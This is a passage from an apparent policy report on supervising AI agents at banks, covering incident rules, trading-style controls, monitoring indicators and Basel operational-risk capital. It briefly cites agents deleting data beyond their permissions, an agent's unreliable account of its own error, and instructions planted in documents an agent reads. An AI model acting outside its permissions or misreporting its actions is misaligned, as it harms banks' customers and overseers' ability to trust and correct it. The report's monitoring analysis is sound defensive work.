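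The agencies' focus on financial risk over paperwork is reasonable, since Knight's compliance reviews did little to protect the firm. But near misses and missing records are the earliest evidence of many faults, and a supervisor who waits for material harm will often act too late.

Officials disagree about the right approach. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap new limits on bank examiners because of AI risks. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse regulators' practice of leaving AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favours lighter treatment for low-risk uses, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). Her approach would still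 allow strict rules for agents that move money, as long as banks classify their agents honestly.

### How other jurisdictions compare

The table lists the main rules that would apply to a bank's own agent. Of the binding ones, only the EU's rules on credit scoring were written with AI in mind.

| | Binding rules | Records | Who is accountable | What the bank must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | General duty to operate safely, consumer law | No log specific to agents | The bank's board and management | Serious computer incidents, within 36 hours |
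| Singapore | Rules on technology risk | Inventory of AI uses, under proposed guidelines | Board and senior management | Severe technology incidents, within one hour |
| United Kingdom | Rules on resilience, customer treatment and senior managers | Inventory of models at larger banks, as an expectation | Named senior managers | Anything regulators would reasonably expect to know |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the AI Act for credit scoring from December 2027 | All technology incidents, and later the logs of credit-scoring systems | The bank's management body | Major technology incidents, within 24 hours at most |

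In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Banks would list their uses of AI, judge how much harm each could do, and set controls to match. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers whether a bank follows them when it assesses the bank. Under MAS's binding rules, which cover technology in general, a bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a severe incident and normally has 14 days to explain the cause.

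British regulators have preferred to apply existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. The PRA's guidance on model risk, in force since 2024, defines a model broadly enough to include systems that produce text or other non-numerical output. The guidance can therefore cover AI agents, which SR 26-2 does not, but it applies only to banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

The UK's clearest advantage is that its regulators can fine the manager responsible for a function as well as the bank. The PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, who had relied on a supplier's assurances. A manager in charge of payments would probably find it just as hard to blame an agent or the company that sold it.

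DORA has applied to EU banks since January 2025. It requires them to record every technology incident and report major ones to regulators. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. An update is due within a further 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. From December 2027 the AI Act will add duties for systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, including human oversight and logs that banks must keep for at least six months. Those duties will not apply to an agent that only matches payments.

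In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which has no power to bind banks, suggested indicators that national authorities could use to track the spread of AI and banks' dependence on a few suppliers. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are already pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI.

In all four places, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the bank discovers or classifies it, so the deadline does not shorten the detection lag. Commonwealth Bank could have met a one-hour deadline even after leaving deposits unreported for almost three years.

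It is also unclear which of an agent's errors count as incidents. The American rule covers accidental harm to systems and data as well as breaches, so a deleted customer database could qualify even without an attacker. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as a duty to report serious breaches. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a bank's systems and harms its data or services. If an agent uses its normal permissions to send 20,000 wrong payments, one bank might decide that its systems were secure and report nothing, while another might report a major loss of data integrity. A chatbot that misstates customers' refund rights would probably not count under either rule.

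### The precedent in automated trading

Regulators have already written detailed rules for software that can lose a lot of money before a person reacts. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011, applies to brokers with direct access to American markets. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and reject orders that are the wrong size or price or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

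The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and is more specific. An investment firm must test its trading programs away from live markets and limit their activity when it first uses them. It must cap the value and volume of orders, and its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders, and be able to trace each order to the program and the trader or client responsible.

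RTS 6 also includes a control called a throttle, which switches a system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's faulty program made about 19,000 trades for each of 212 customer orders. A throttle set at 1,000 trades per order would have limited it to at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual total, without having to detect the fault.

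A rule alone does not guarantee a working control. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed, but Knight's $2 million limit could not block any orders. Citigroup's London desk was subject to similar British rules when it sent $1.4 billion of mistaken orders to market. A supervisor that adopts such rules for agents should therefore check that the limits work, for example by having the bank submit an oversized test payment.

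### Which trading rules suit agents

A program can check the amount of a payment or share order before the bank sends it, but many other tasks have no comparable number to check.

| Trading rule | Agent that pays suppliers | Agent that answers customers or closes money-laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | Cap each payment and the daily total | No amount measures the harm |
| Throttle | Pause after a set number of payments | Pause after a set number of cases |
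| Tests away from live systems | Use past invoices and false ones | Possible, but customers may ask things nobody tested |
| Alerts within seconds | When a payment breaks a limit | Only for events a program can recognise |
| Kill function | Stop the agent and cancel queued payments | Stop the agent, although customers keep the wrong answers |

A numerical limit works when harm rises with the quantity it limits. Closing 500 harmless alerts is good work, but closing one about a money-laundering syndicate can be a serious failure. A limit on the number of alerts closed could block the harmless closures and still allow the harmful one. The bank could instead limit the consequences by letting the agent close only alerts about small sums, or by holding its decisions for a day while staff check a sample.

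Volume limits also do little against damage that an agent does in one step, such as the deletion at PocketOS. To prevent such damage, the bank has to rely on narrow permissions and delayed deletion.

A kill function has to do more for an AI agent than for trading software. The agent may have scheduled payments for later, passed part of its task to another agent, or stopped halfway through updating a record. The bank therefore has to cancel the agent's credentials and queued actions together, then check which tasks the agent left unfinished.

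Two parts of the trading rules would apply almost unchanged to AI agents. A bank should hold the controls itself, as brokers must, because a stop button that only the AI supplier can press is of little use if the supplier's systems are failing. The bank should also be able to trace every action to a particular agent and to the person responsible for that agent.

### A monitoring scheme for agents

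The following scheme is inferred from the failures in the loss record, not taken from a supervisor's proposal. Parts of it overlap with controls the OCC's guide describes as optional.

| Indicator | What the bank records | Case behind it | Overlap with the OCC's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes from the first wrong action to the last, in drills and real incidents | Knight Capital | Testing of containment and suspension |
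| Approvals overturned | Share of approved actions that a later check reverses | Citibank's Revlon payment | Level of human review |
| Silent errors | Error rate in a random sample of work that nobody is likely to complain about | Commonwealth Bank | Monitoring of rare, harmful events |
| Actions outside permissions | Blocked attempts and successful ones, counted separately | PocketOS | Documented limits on access and actions |
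| Version changes | Date of each change to the model, instructions, tools or documents | Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 | Review after material changes |
| Near misses | Errors reversed in time, with the amount at risk | Citigroup's $81 trillion credit | Internal reports of incidents |
| AI flag | Whether an agent chose or carried out the action behind a loss | The EU's new taxonomy, which has no AI flag | None |

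A bank can calculate the *time to stop* it needs from the loss it is willing to accept. An agent that makes 500 payments an hour, and loses €2,000 on each one that goes wrong, can lose €1 million an hour. If the bank can accept a loss of €250,000, it has 15 minutes to stop the agent. It should run some drills at night and on public holidays, since the Bangladesh Bank thieves struck at the start of a weekend and Citigroup's $444 billion order came on a holiday. The slowest drill result is more useful than the average, because one slow response can cost more than all the fast ones combined.

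A low share of *approvals overturned* might mean that the agent and its reviewers rarely make mistakes, or that the later check misses them. Planting mistakes can help the bank tell which. Suppose the later check reverses 20 of 10,000 approved actions. If it also finds 80% of the planted mistakes, the approved actions probably contained about 25 real mistakes, 5 of which the check missed. If it finds only 20%, they probably contained about 100, 80 of which it missed. These estimates will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones.

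If staff check n random cases for *silent errors* and find none, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. After 300 cases with no errors found, the rate could still be close to 1%.

The bank should investigate every successful *action outside permissions*, because each one means a control has failed. A blocked attempt shows that the control worked, but a sudden rise in blocked attempts could mean that someone has planted instructions in the documents the agent reads. This indicator does not cover harm an agent does within its permissions, such as paying an approved supplier twice.

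A record of *version changes* lets the bank compare results before and after each change, though small samples will rarely show whether the change made the agent worse. Suppose staff find 2 errors in 500 cases before an update and 5 in 500 afterwards. If the update had no effect, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least 5 of the 7 errors came after it. With 2,000 cases before and 2,000 after, and the same error rates, the corresponding chance is about 2%. The bank will learn more from each case if it runs the same test cases on both versions.

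The number of *near misses* is hard to interpret because it rises when staff get better at reporting them. If a bank rewards managers for a low count, they may report fewer, much as Wells Fargo's employees learned to satisfy the checks on their sales. The bonuses of the people who calculate these indicators should not depend on the agent's success.

An *AI flag* needs a definition that staff can apply quickly. The bank could flag a loss whenever an agent chose or carried out the action that led to it, even if a person approved the action or a supplier caused the fault. This would include some losses that were not the agent's fault, but staff could identify those later much more easily than they could find losses that nobody had flagged.

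### What supervisors could add at little cost

Two of these indicators would be more useful to a supervisor than to any one bank, and both would fit in reports that banks already make. If every bank used the same AI flag, supervisors could see whether losses from agents were rising and whether several banks had the same fault. If incident reports included how many minutes it took to stop each fault, supervisors could compare banks' responses to real faults with their responses in drills.

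Supervisors could also make clear that banks may have to report an agent's errors even without an outage or attack. A reasonable rule would cover errors with a common cause that together affect more than a certain number of customers or payments, even if the bank later reverses them. The threshold would have to be fairly high, because regulators who receive thousands of trivial reports could miss the important ones.

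For agents that can move money or delete records, supervisors could also require hard limits and a tested stop function. The trading rules are a good model because they prescribe results rather than a particular technology. The case for detailed rules is weaker for agents that draft documents for staff, because they usually cannot do much harm until somebody acts on their work.

### What the monitoring would cost

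Most of the cost is staff time. A bank could estimate it for one agent as follows, using invented but plausible figures:

| Work in a year | Hours |
|---|---|
| Check 600 silent tasks, at 20 minutes each | 200 |
| Run four drills, each with five people for four hours | 80 |
| Plant 200 mistakes and review the results, at 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Investigate 500 blocked actions, at 15 minutes each | 125 |
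| Compare 100 differing results after each of six version changes, at 10 minutes each | 100 |
| Total | 555 |

This is about a third of one employee's year, or roughly €33,000 at €100,000 a year. The payment agent in the earlier example saved €160,000 a year in ordinary errors, so the monitoring would be worthwhile even without counting the benefit of shortening a major fault. But a bank with 40 agents would need 13 employees to monitor them all, and many of those agents would save far less. It would make sense for the bank to apply the full scheme only to agents that can cause large or irreversible harm, and to log the actions and flag the losses of the others.

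Storing the logs costs much less. If each case produces 200 kilobytes of text, a million cases fill 200 gigabytes, which cost a few euros a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the logs contain customers' messages and account details. The longer a bank keeps them, the more data a thief could steal, but deleting them after a few months could leave the bank unable to investigate a complaint about bad advice. The bank could restrict access to the logs and remove personal details that investigators do not need.

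### Logs do not show why an agent acted

A complete log shows what an agent read, wrote and did, but it may not show a bank why the agent made a mistake. The agent's own explanation may be unreliable, as in the Replit case. The written reasoning that some models produce before they act can also leave out what influenced them.

Many of the controls above work even if the bank does not understand why the agent failed. A cap blocks an oversized payment whatever caused it, and staff can stop the agent and reverse its entries before anyone knows what went wrong.

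The reason for an error matters more when the bank wants to prevent it from recurring. If the bank has kept the agent's inputs, it can test a possible cause by running the case again with one thing changed. Suppose an agent paid an invoice twice, and investigators suspect that a note in the margin led it to do so. They run the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, in a copy of the system that cannot send money. If the agent pays twice in 18 of the runs with the note and in none of the runs without it, the note is very likely part of the cause, even if the agent gives a different explanation.

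These tests require the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time a customer complains. A bank could ask for a contract that keeps old versions available for investigations, or choose a model it can store itself.

The objection is strongest when the bank must give someone a reason. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and the AI Act will give Europeans a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Repeated tests could show that an applicant's income affected the result, but they may not separate the effects of several facts that the model used together. If a bank cannot establish the main reasons for a refusal, it should not let the agent make that decision. It could use the agent to collect the documents and make the decision with a simpler scoring model that lets it calculate the reasons.

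## How a loss caused by an AI agent would affect bank capital

When an AI agent causes a loss, it reduces the bank's capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors do. The loss may also increase the capital the bank has to hold in future, depending largely on where the bank is. In Canada or Singapore, a large loss automatically raises the requirement for ten years, while in the EU the same loss has little or no automatic effect.

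A common formula, known as Pillar 1, sets part of a bank's required capital. A supervisor can add more for a particular bank's risks under Pillar 2. The Basel formula has no separate charge for AI, and neither do the main elements of the latest American plan, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Under Pillar 1, an agent can therefore change a bank's operational-risk capital only by changing the bank's income or recorded losses.

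### The Basel formula

The formula comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. It starts with the business indicator, an income-based measure of the bank's size. The indicator adds up three-year averages of income from interest, leases and dividends; income from fees and other services; and trading results.

The bank then applies rates that rise with size: 12% on the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. The result is the indicator component. For a bank with an indicator of €10 billion, the calculation is:

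indicator component = (€1 billion × 12%) + (€9 billion × 15%) = €1.47 billion

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years, after recoveries. The internal loss multiplier compares the two components:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The bank's operational-risk capital is the indicator component times the multiplier. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is 1. A bank with no recorded losses would have a multiplier of about 0.54, so a clean record can cut the requirement by at most 46%. Banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less normally skip the multiplier and hold capital equal to 12% of the indicator.

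Regulators often express the result as risk-weighted assets by multiplying it by 12.5, because the basic minimum capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets. Most banks must also hold buffers above that minimum, so a higher requirement raises the total capital they need by more than the formula alone gives.

### A loss of €500 million

Suppose the bank in the example has lost €98 million a year on average, which gives a multiplier of 1. A common fault in one of its agents then costs it an extra €500 million.

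| | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual losses | €98 million | €148 million |
| Loss component | €1.47 billion | €2.22 billion |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.13 |
| Required capital | €1.47 billion | €1.67 billion |

The requirement rises by about €197 million. The bank also has €500 million less capital, ignoring tax, so its position against the requirement worsens by almost €700 million.

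The bank keeps the €197 million, but it has to raise the money from shareholders or retain it from profits, which usually costs more than borrowing. If the difference is 8% a year, the extra capital costs about €16 million a year, or about €158 million over the ten years that the loss stays in the average. The requirement then falls back in a single step, even if the bank has not improved its controls.

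Capital rises more slowly than losses do:

| Loss caused by the agent | Increase in required capital | Increase as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €17 million | 44% |
| €500 million | €197 million | 39% |
| €5 billion | €1.16 billion | 23% |

The €40 million loss is the five-day payment fault from the earlier comparison of staff and agents. The fault would increase the bank's capital requirement, but the agent's savings on ordinary errors would not reduce the requirement, because those errors are too small to record. If an agent prevented enough larger errors to halve the bank's recorded losses, from €98 million to €49 million a year, the requirement would eventually fall by about €250 million.

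A loss enters the average when the bank records it in its accounts. If an agent gives customers bad advice in 2026 and the bank pays for it in 2032, its capital requirement will be higher from then until the early 2040s. By then the bank may have replaced the agent several times.

The multiplier also gives banks a reason not to group small, related errors. If the bank groups thousands of small refunds into one €10 million event, its required capital rises by about €4 million instead of staying the same.

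### Where past losses do not affect the formula

The Basel rules let national regulators set the multiplier at 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists what most of the jurisdictions below have decided.

| Jurisdiction | Do past losses change the multiplier? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | 2023 |
| Singapore | Yes | July 2024 |
| Switzerland | Yes | January 2025 |
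| India | Yes | None listed |
| Australia | No | January 2023 |
| European Union | No | January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No | January 2027 |
| United States | No, under the March 2026 proposal | Not yet final on 1 December 2026 |

South Africa has consulted on using past losses for its larger banks.

With the multiplier fixed at 1, the €500 million loss adds nothing through the loss component. It could still have a small effect through the business indicator, because Basel counts operational losses as other operating expenses. The indicator uses the larger of those expenses and other operating income, so the loss matters only if the expenses, including the loss, exceed the income. At most, it would add €167 million to the indicator's three-year average and €25 million to the example bank's capital requirement.

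ORX summarises the PRA's reasons for fixing the multiplier. If the multiplier varied with losses, capital would rise more slowly than losses, as in the table above, so the formula would respond weakly to very large ones. Rare events differ so much that one is seldom a good predictor of the next. The formula also gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year, although the bank's business may have changed. The PRA prefers to deal with large losses through Pillar 2.

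The objection to using old losses is the best supported, but Curti and Migueis's results support a shorter or weighted average as much as they support having no average. A recent €500 million loss through an agent is probably evidence about the bank's controls, even if the next fault will be different.

When the multiplier is fixed, banks can't lower their capital requirement by keeping a recorded loss small or leaving related losses ungrouped. They therefore have less reason to do either, which helps the study of AI losses. Basel still requires these banks to disclose their loss history.

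### The American proposal

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued their proposal on 19 March 2026. It would be mandatory for the largest American banks, currently nine holding companies, and optional for others. On 1 December Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman had told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the month.

These banks now calculate their capital requirements in two ways and must meet the stricter result. One method has no separate charge for operational risk. The other, which uses the banks' own models, has one but rarely gives the stricter result. The proposal would replace both with a single method that includes a standard charge for operational risk.

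The new charge would use the Basel rates of 12%, 15% and 18%, with dollar thresholds but without the multiplier. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the agencies estimated $927 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk at the nine companies, compared with $1,745 billion under the banks' own models.

The proposal also keeps operational losses out of the business indicator, according to a comment letter from the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other business groups. A loss at an American bank would therefore not change the formula's result, whereas under Basel it could have a small effect. The agencies would still require banks to collect data on loss events, generally those of $20,000 or more. The groups support dropping the multiplier but want the data requirement to apply only to future events.

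### Replacing staff with agents

The business indicator does not change when a bank replaces people with agents. Basel excludes salaries, IT costs and fees for outsourced IT from the calculation. If a bank cuts €60 million of salaries and pays €20 million for agents to do the same work, its income from customers is unchanged, and so is its indicator.

Two banks with the same income can therefore have the same Pillar 1 requirement even if one lets agents move money without approval and the other uses no agents. The same is true of other technology, so a bank with modern payment software and a bank with a neglected system have the same requirement if their income and losses match.

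The indicator can move in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent's mistakes drive customers away and the bank's indicator falls from €10 billion to €9.5 billion. With a fixed multiplier, the capital requirement falls by €75 million even though the bank's controls have just failed. If a good agent attracts customers, the requirement rises. The formula is a reasonable rough measure of how much business could go wrong, but it does not measure how safely the bank does that business.

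Outsourcing could change the indicator slightly. Basel includes fees that a bank pays another company to supply a financial service, such as processing payments, but excludes fees for IT. A bank that hires a payment company that uses agents might therefore have a different indicator from a bank that licenses the same agents and runs them itself, even if the risk to customers is the same.

### What supervisors can add after a failure

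Supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement without waiting for the formula to increase it. Singapore's regulator, MAS, has done this several times to DBS, the country's largest bank, after outages.

| Disruption at DBS | Factor applied to operational-risk assets | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.2 | About S$230 million |
| November 2021 | 1.5 | About S$930 million |
| March and May 2023 | 1.8 | About S$1.6 billion in total |

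The 2010 figures come from Finextra's *MAS raises DBS capital requirement following two day outage*. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Imposes Additional Capital Requirement On DBS Bank* (2022) reproduces the statement in which MAS criticised how the bank had managed the 2021 outage. The Asian Banker's *MAS imposes further additional capital requirement on DBS for banking service disruption* gives the total after the 2023 failures.

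MAS sets its factor separately from the internal loss multiplier, after considering the bank's failings, and the factor can raise capital far more than the formula would. MAS imposed an 80% increase after outages that lasted hours or days. The example bank would need about €5.1 billion of additional losses within ten years for the formula to produce the same increase.

The extra capital that MAS required through the 1.5 factor in February 2022 did not prevent DBS's digital services from failing again in March 2023. Reuters' *Singapore's central bank imposes additional capital requirement of RM5.35bil on DBS Bank* (2023) reported that MAS raised the factor to 1.8 on the day of the second failure that year. In November 2023, MAS barred the bank for six months from making non-essential IT changes or acquiring new businesses. Singapore Law Watch's *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities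 but higher capital buffer stays* reported that MAS lifted those restrictions in April 2024 but kept the factor at 1.8. DBS's *Capital management and planning* shows that at the end of 2025 the bank's operational-risk assets still included a charge for the 2023 disruptions.

We cannot tell from one bank's experience whether the capital charge made DBS more careful. The ban on changes directly limited a common cause of outages, while the capital charge left the bank to decide what to fix.

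The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) instead added a fixed sum, A$1 billion, to Commonwealth Bank's capital requirement in May 2018. It did so after an inquiry into the bank's governance, which followed several incidents, including the missing cash reports. The inquiry found that the bank's operational-risk framework "worked better on paper than in practice" (APRA, 2018). Risk.net's *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on* put the equivalent increase in risk-weighted assets at A$12.5 billion.

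APRA made relief from the capital addition depend on CBA fixing its problems. APRA (2020) halved the addition after an independent reviewer reported significant progress and APRA's own checks supported this. It later removed the rest, according to FX News Group's *APRA removes CBA’s $500M operational risk capital add-on*. This gives banks a better incentive than the formula's ten-year average, because fixing the problem sooner can bring relief sooner.

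Regulators can also increase such additions over time. FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ* reported that APRA required ANZ, another large Australian bank, to hold an extra A$500 million in capital in 2019. APRA added A$250 million some years later and then raised the total to A$1 billion because weaknesses in risk management persisted. As with DBS, holding more capital did not by itself fix the problem.

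### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, a bank asks people who know the process to describe a serious event that has not happened yet, work out what would go wrong, and estimate how much it would cost and how often it might occur. The method suits AI agents because they have almost no loss history.

Suppose an agent sends 5,000 payments an hour, averaging €4,000 each, and a single fault sends them all to the wrong accounts. If the bank eventually recovers three quarters of the money, it loses €5 million for every hour the fault lasts.

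| Time taken to stop the agent | Money sent to the wrong accounts | Loss after recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €20 million | €5 million |
| 16 hours (two working days) | €320 million | €80 million |
| 40 hours (one working week) | €800 million | €200 million |

The capital requirement depends almost entirely on how long the bank is assumed to take to stop its agents. A bank that wants a low requirement therefore has a reason to assume one hour. Its supervisor could accept that figure only if the bank stopped its agents in less than an hour in every unannounced drill, and use a longer time otherwise. A bank could then reduce its capital requirement by stopping its agents faster. The assumed recovery rate needs similar evidence, since Citibank recovered less than half of its mistaken Revlon payment without going to court.

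A bank with many agents also has to estimate how many could fail together. Suppose it has 40 agents, each with a 2% chance a year of a fault that costs €80 million. If the faults are unrelated, the bank will have three or fewer faults in more than 99% of years, so €240 million would cover its losses in those years. If all 40 agents run on one model with the same defect, they could all fail at once and cost €3.2 billion.

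Neither figure is a sensible requirement without more information. The agents may use the same model for such different tasks that one defect affects only a few of them. The bank could test this by giving every agent the same kinds of difficult case and recording which agents fail on the same kinds.

Scenario analysis is weak because experts can easily choose the wrong event. Before 2012, Knight's staff would probably not have described a disused function restarting on one server. But a scenario does not need to identify the right cause if it starts from what the system can do. Anyone who asked how many orders SMARS could send before someone stopped it would have seen the danger.

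### Operational losses in American stress tests

The Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical severe recession. The projected fall in a bank's capital helps determine its stress capital buffer, which is at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls below its buffer faces limits on how much it can pay shareholders.

The test counts projected operational losses as a reduction in income. If the Federal Reserve projects higher losses for a bank, the bank's capital falls further in the test and the buffer it must hold may rise. Operational losses can therefore affect American capital requirements even without the multiplier.

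On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average the stress test results over two years and to invite public comment each year on its models and scenarios, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile.

Averaging delays the effect of a bad result. Suppose higher projected operational losses would raise a bank's buffer from 3% to 3.4% of risk-weighted assets under a single year's test. With two-year averaging, the buffer would rise to 3.2% in the first year and reach 3.4% only if the next test gave the same result. A bank whose result stays below the 2.5% minimum would see no change in its buffer.

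The agencies expected the new formula in the March proposal to raise requirements for operational risk, and the planned changes to stress-test models to lower them. Debevoise reproduced the agencies' estimate that the two changes together would raise the requirements at the nine companies from $113 billion to $130 billion, or by 14.9%.

The Bank Policy Institute objected that the two charges overlap. It estimated that, for eight of the nine companies, the charges would together equal 20.9% of annual revenue. Operational losses were 15.5% of revenue in 2008, the worst year in the ORX data it used. The group therefore wants a flat rate of 12% in the formula, which would cut risk-weighted assets at the eight largest companies by $272 billion.

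There is some double counting, but the comparison does not show that each bank has enough capital. A loss that averages 15.5% across eight banks could be much higher at one of them, and the others have no duty to share their capital with it. The worst past year is also a weak guide to losses from a technology that was not in use then.

The Federal Reserve could add an operational shock separate from the recession scenario, such as the loss of one widely used model for two weeks, and test all the banks that depend on that model at the same time. Combining the two would be awkward because, although customers may default together in a recession, a faulty model update could just as easily arrive in a good year. Outsiders could propose this separate test during the new yearly comment period.

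### Insurance against an agent's mistakes

Insurance can reduce the loss that enters the Basel formula, but only after the insurer has paid. If the example bank recovers €200 million of its €500 million loss, its requirement rises by about €123 million instead of €197 million. Where the multiplier is fixed at 1, insurance does not change the formula's result, because the business indicator excludes both premiums and payouts.

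Whether an insurance policy covers an agent's mistake depends on the policy's wording. A cyber-attack policy may cover only losses caused by an intruder, and a crime policy only those caused by a thief. An agent that pays the wrong supplier without outside interference meets neither condition. Professional liability insurance might cover bad advice to a customer but not a wrong entry in the bank's own ledger. The bank therefore needs to ask its insurer whether particular events are covered, including errors by an agent that used valid permissions and worked as its vendor intended.

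Shared models make this risk harder to insure. If 50 banks each have a 2% yearly chance of an unrelated fault, their insurer can expect about one claim a year. If they instead share a 2% yearly chance of a defect that hits all 50 together, the average is the same, but the insurer has no claims in most years and 50 in a bad one. It would need much more capital to survive that year, and would probably charge more or cap its total payout.

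Alternatively, a contract can make the AI supplier pay. Any amount the supplier pays directly does not enter the average. But this protection depends on the supplier's ability to pay many customers at once, and the contract may cap the payment at a small fraction of the damage.

### Is capital the right tool?

Critics of operational-risk capital can argue that it does little to address the cause of a loss. More capital would not have added the missing code to Commonwealth Bank's search or unfrozen the accounts of Bank of America's customers. A supervisor who wants a bank to fix its controls can order it to do so, restrict its growth, or switch off the system.

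The cost comparison supports this view. At an 8% cost of capital, the example bank pays about €16 million a year for its extra €197 million of capital. The same money would cover the previous section's monitoring scheme for more than 400 agents at €33,000 each. If that monitoring shortened even one serious fault, it could save far more than the capital would.

But controls can fail, so a bank needs enough capital to cover losses from mistakes that its managers and supervisors failed to foresee. Preventing Knight's faulty release would have cost little, yet once the trades were complete, better controls could not undo the loss. The firm survived only because others put in money.

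The case for extra capital is therefore strongest where an agent could cause a sudden loss large enough to threaten the bank. It is weak for a chatbot that misleads a few customers each day. Those customers need correct answers and compensation, which the bank can usually afford to provide.

### Options for agents

Regulators could treat agents in at least five ways. The table applies each to the example bank, keeping its multiplier at 1 unless the treatment changes it. The scenario uses the 16-hour fault above, the temporary addition uses the factor that MAS applied in 2022, and the permissions charge is invented.

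| Option | Extra capital before any loss | Extra capital after a €500 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | None, or up to €25 million |
| Restored multiplier | None at average losses of €98 million | €197 million for ten years |
| Scenario-based addition | €80 million | Depends on the revised scenario |
| Temporary addition after an incident | None | €735 million until the bank fixes the problem |
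| Charge of 10% of what agents can pay out in a day | €40 million if the limit is €400 million | The same, unless the limit changes |

*No change* is simple and avoids a charge based on guesswork. Agents may well reduce ordinary errors, and a new charge could delay their use. Supervisors can still act under Pillar 2 when they find a weakness, but they may not find it before the loss, particularly if they have no common measure of how many agents a bank uses or what those agents can do.

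Restoring the multiplier would raise capital requirements for banks with poor loss records and lower them for banks with good ones, without anyone having to decide which losses involve AI. Losses caused by an agent would count the same as those caused by a careless employee. But the requirement would respond only after a loss reached the accounts, and old scandals unrelated to a bank's agents would also raise it. Averaging losses over fewer years would reduce the second problem but make the requirement less stable.

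Supervisors can set *scenario-based additions* to capital before the first loss and take account of how quickly the bank can stop an agent. This requires skilled supervisors, and two teams could reach very different figures for the same bank. Supervisors could reduce the difference by specifying the same few events for every bank, such as a day of misdirected payments, while each bank supplied its own payment volumes and drill results.

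*Temporary additions after an incident* are based on evidence of an actual failure, and the bank can have them removed by making improvements. Supervisors in Singapore and Australia have already used them without new rules for AI. But they come too late to cover the first loss, and raising requirements on a weakened bank could make its position worse. A supervisor could avoid this by restricting the agent immediately and giving the bank time to build up the capital.

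A *charge tied to permissions* would reward a bank for limiting what its agents can do. In the table, halving the daily limit would halve the charge, and the bank would not need a loss history or a forecast to calculate it. Banks might split one agent into ten smaller ones, so the charge would have to apply to their combined limit. It should also cover conventional software with the same permissions, or a bank could lower its requirement by replacing an agent with a program as dangerous as Knight's. The charge would still miss harm that a payment limit does not cap, such as bad advice or a wrongly closed money-laundering alert.

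The available evidence favours leaving the common formula alone for now and using scenarios for the few agents that can move large sums or disable an important service. Supervisors in many countries can already do this at individual banks, and they can adjust the figures as drills and real incidents provide better data. To have a sound basis for setting a rate for every bank, regulators would first need several years of loss records that reliably flag AI involvement, so that they could check whether banks with many agents lose more than their income would predict.
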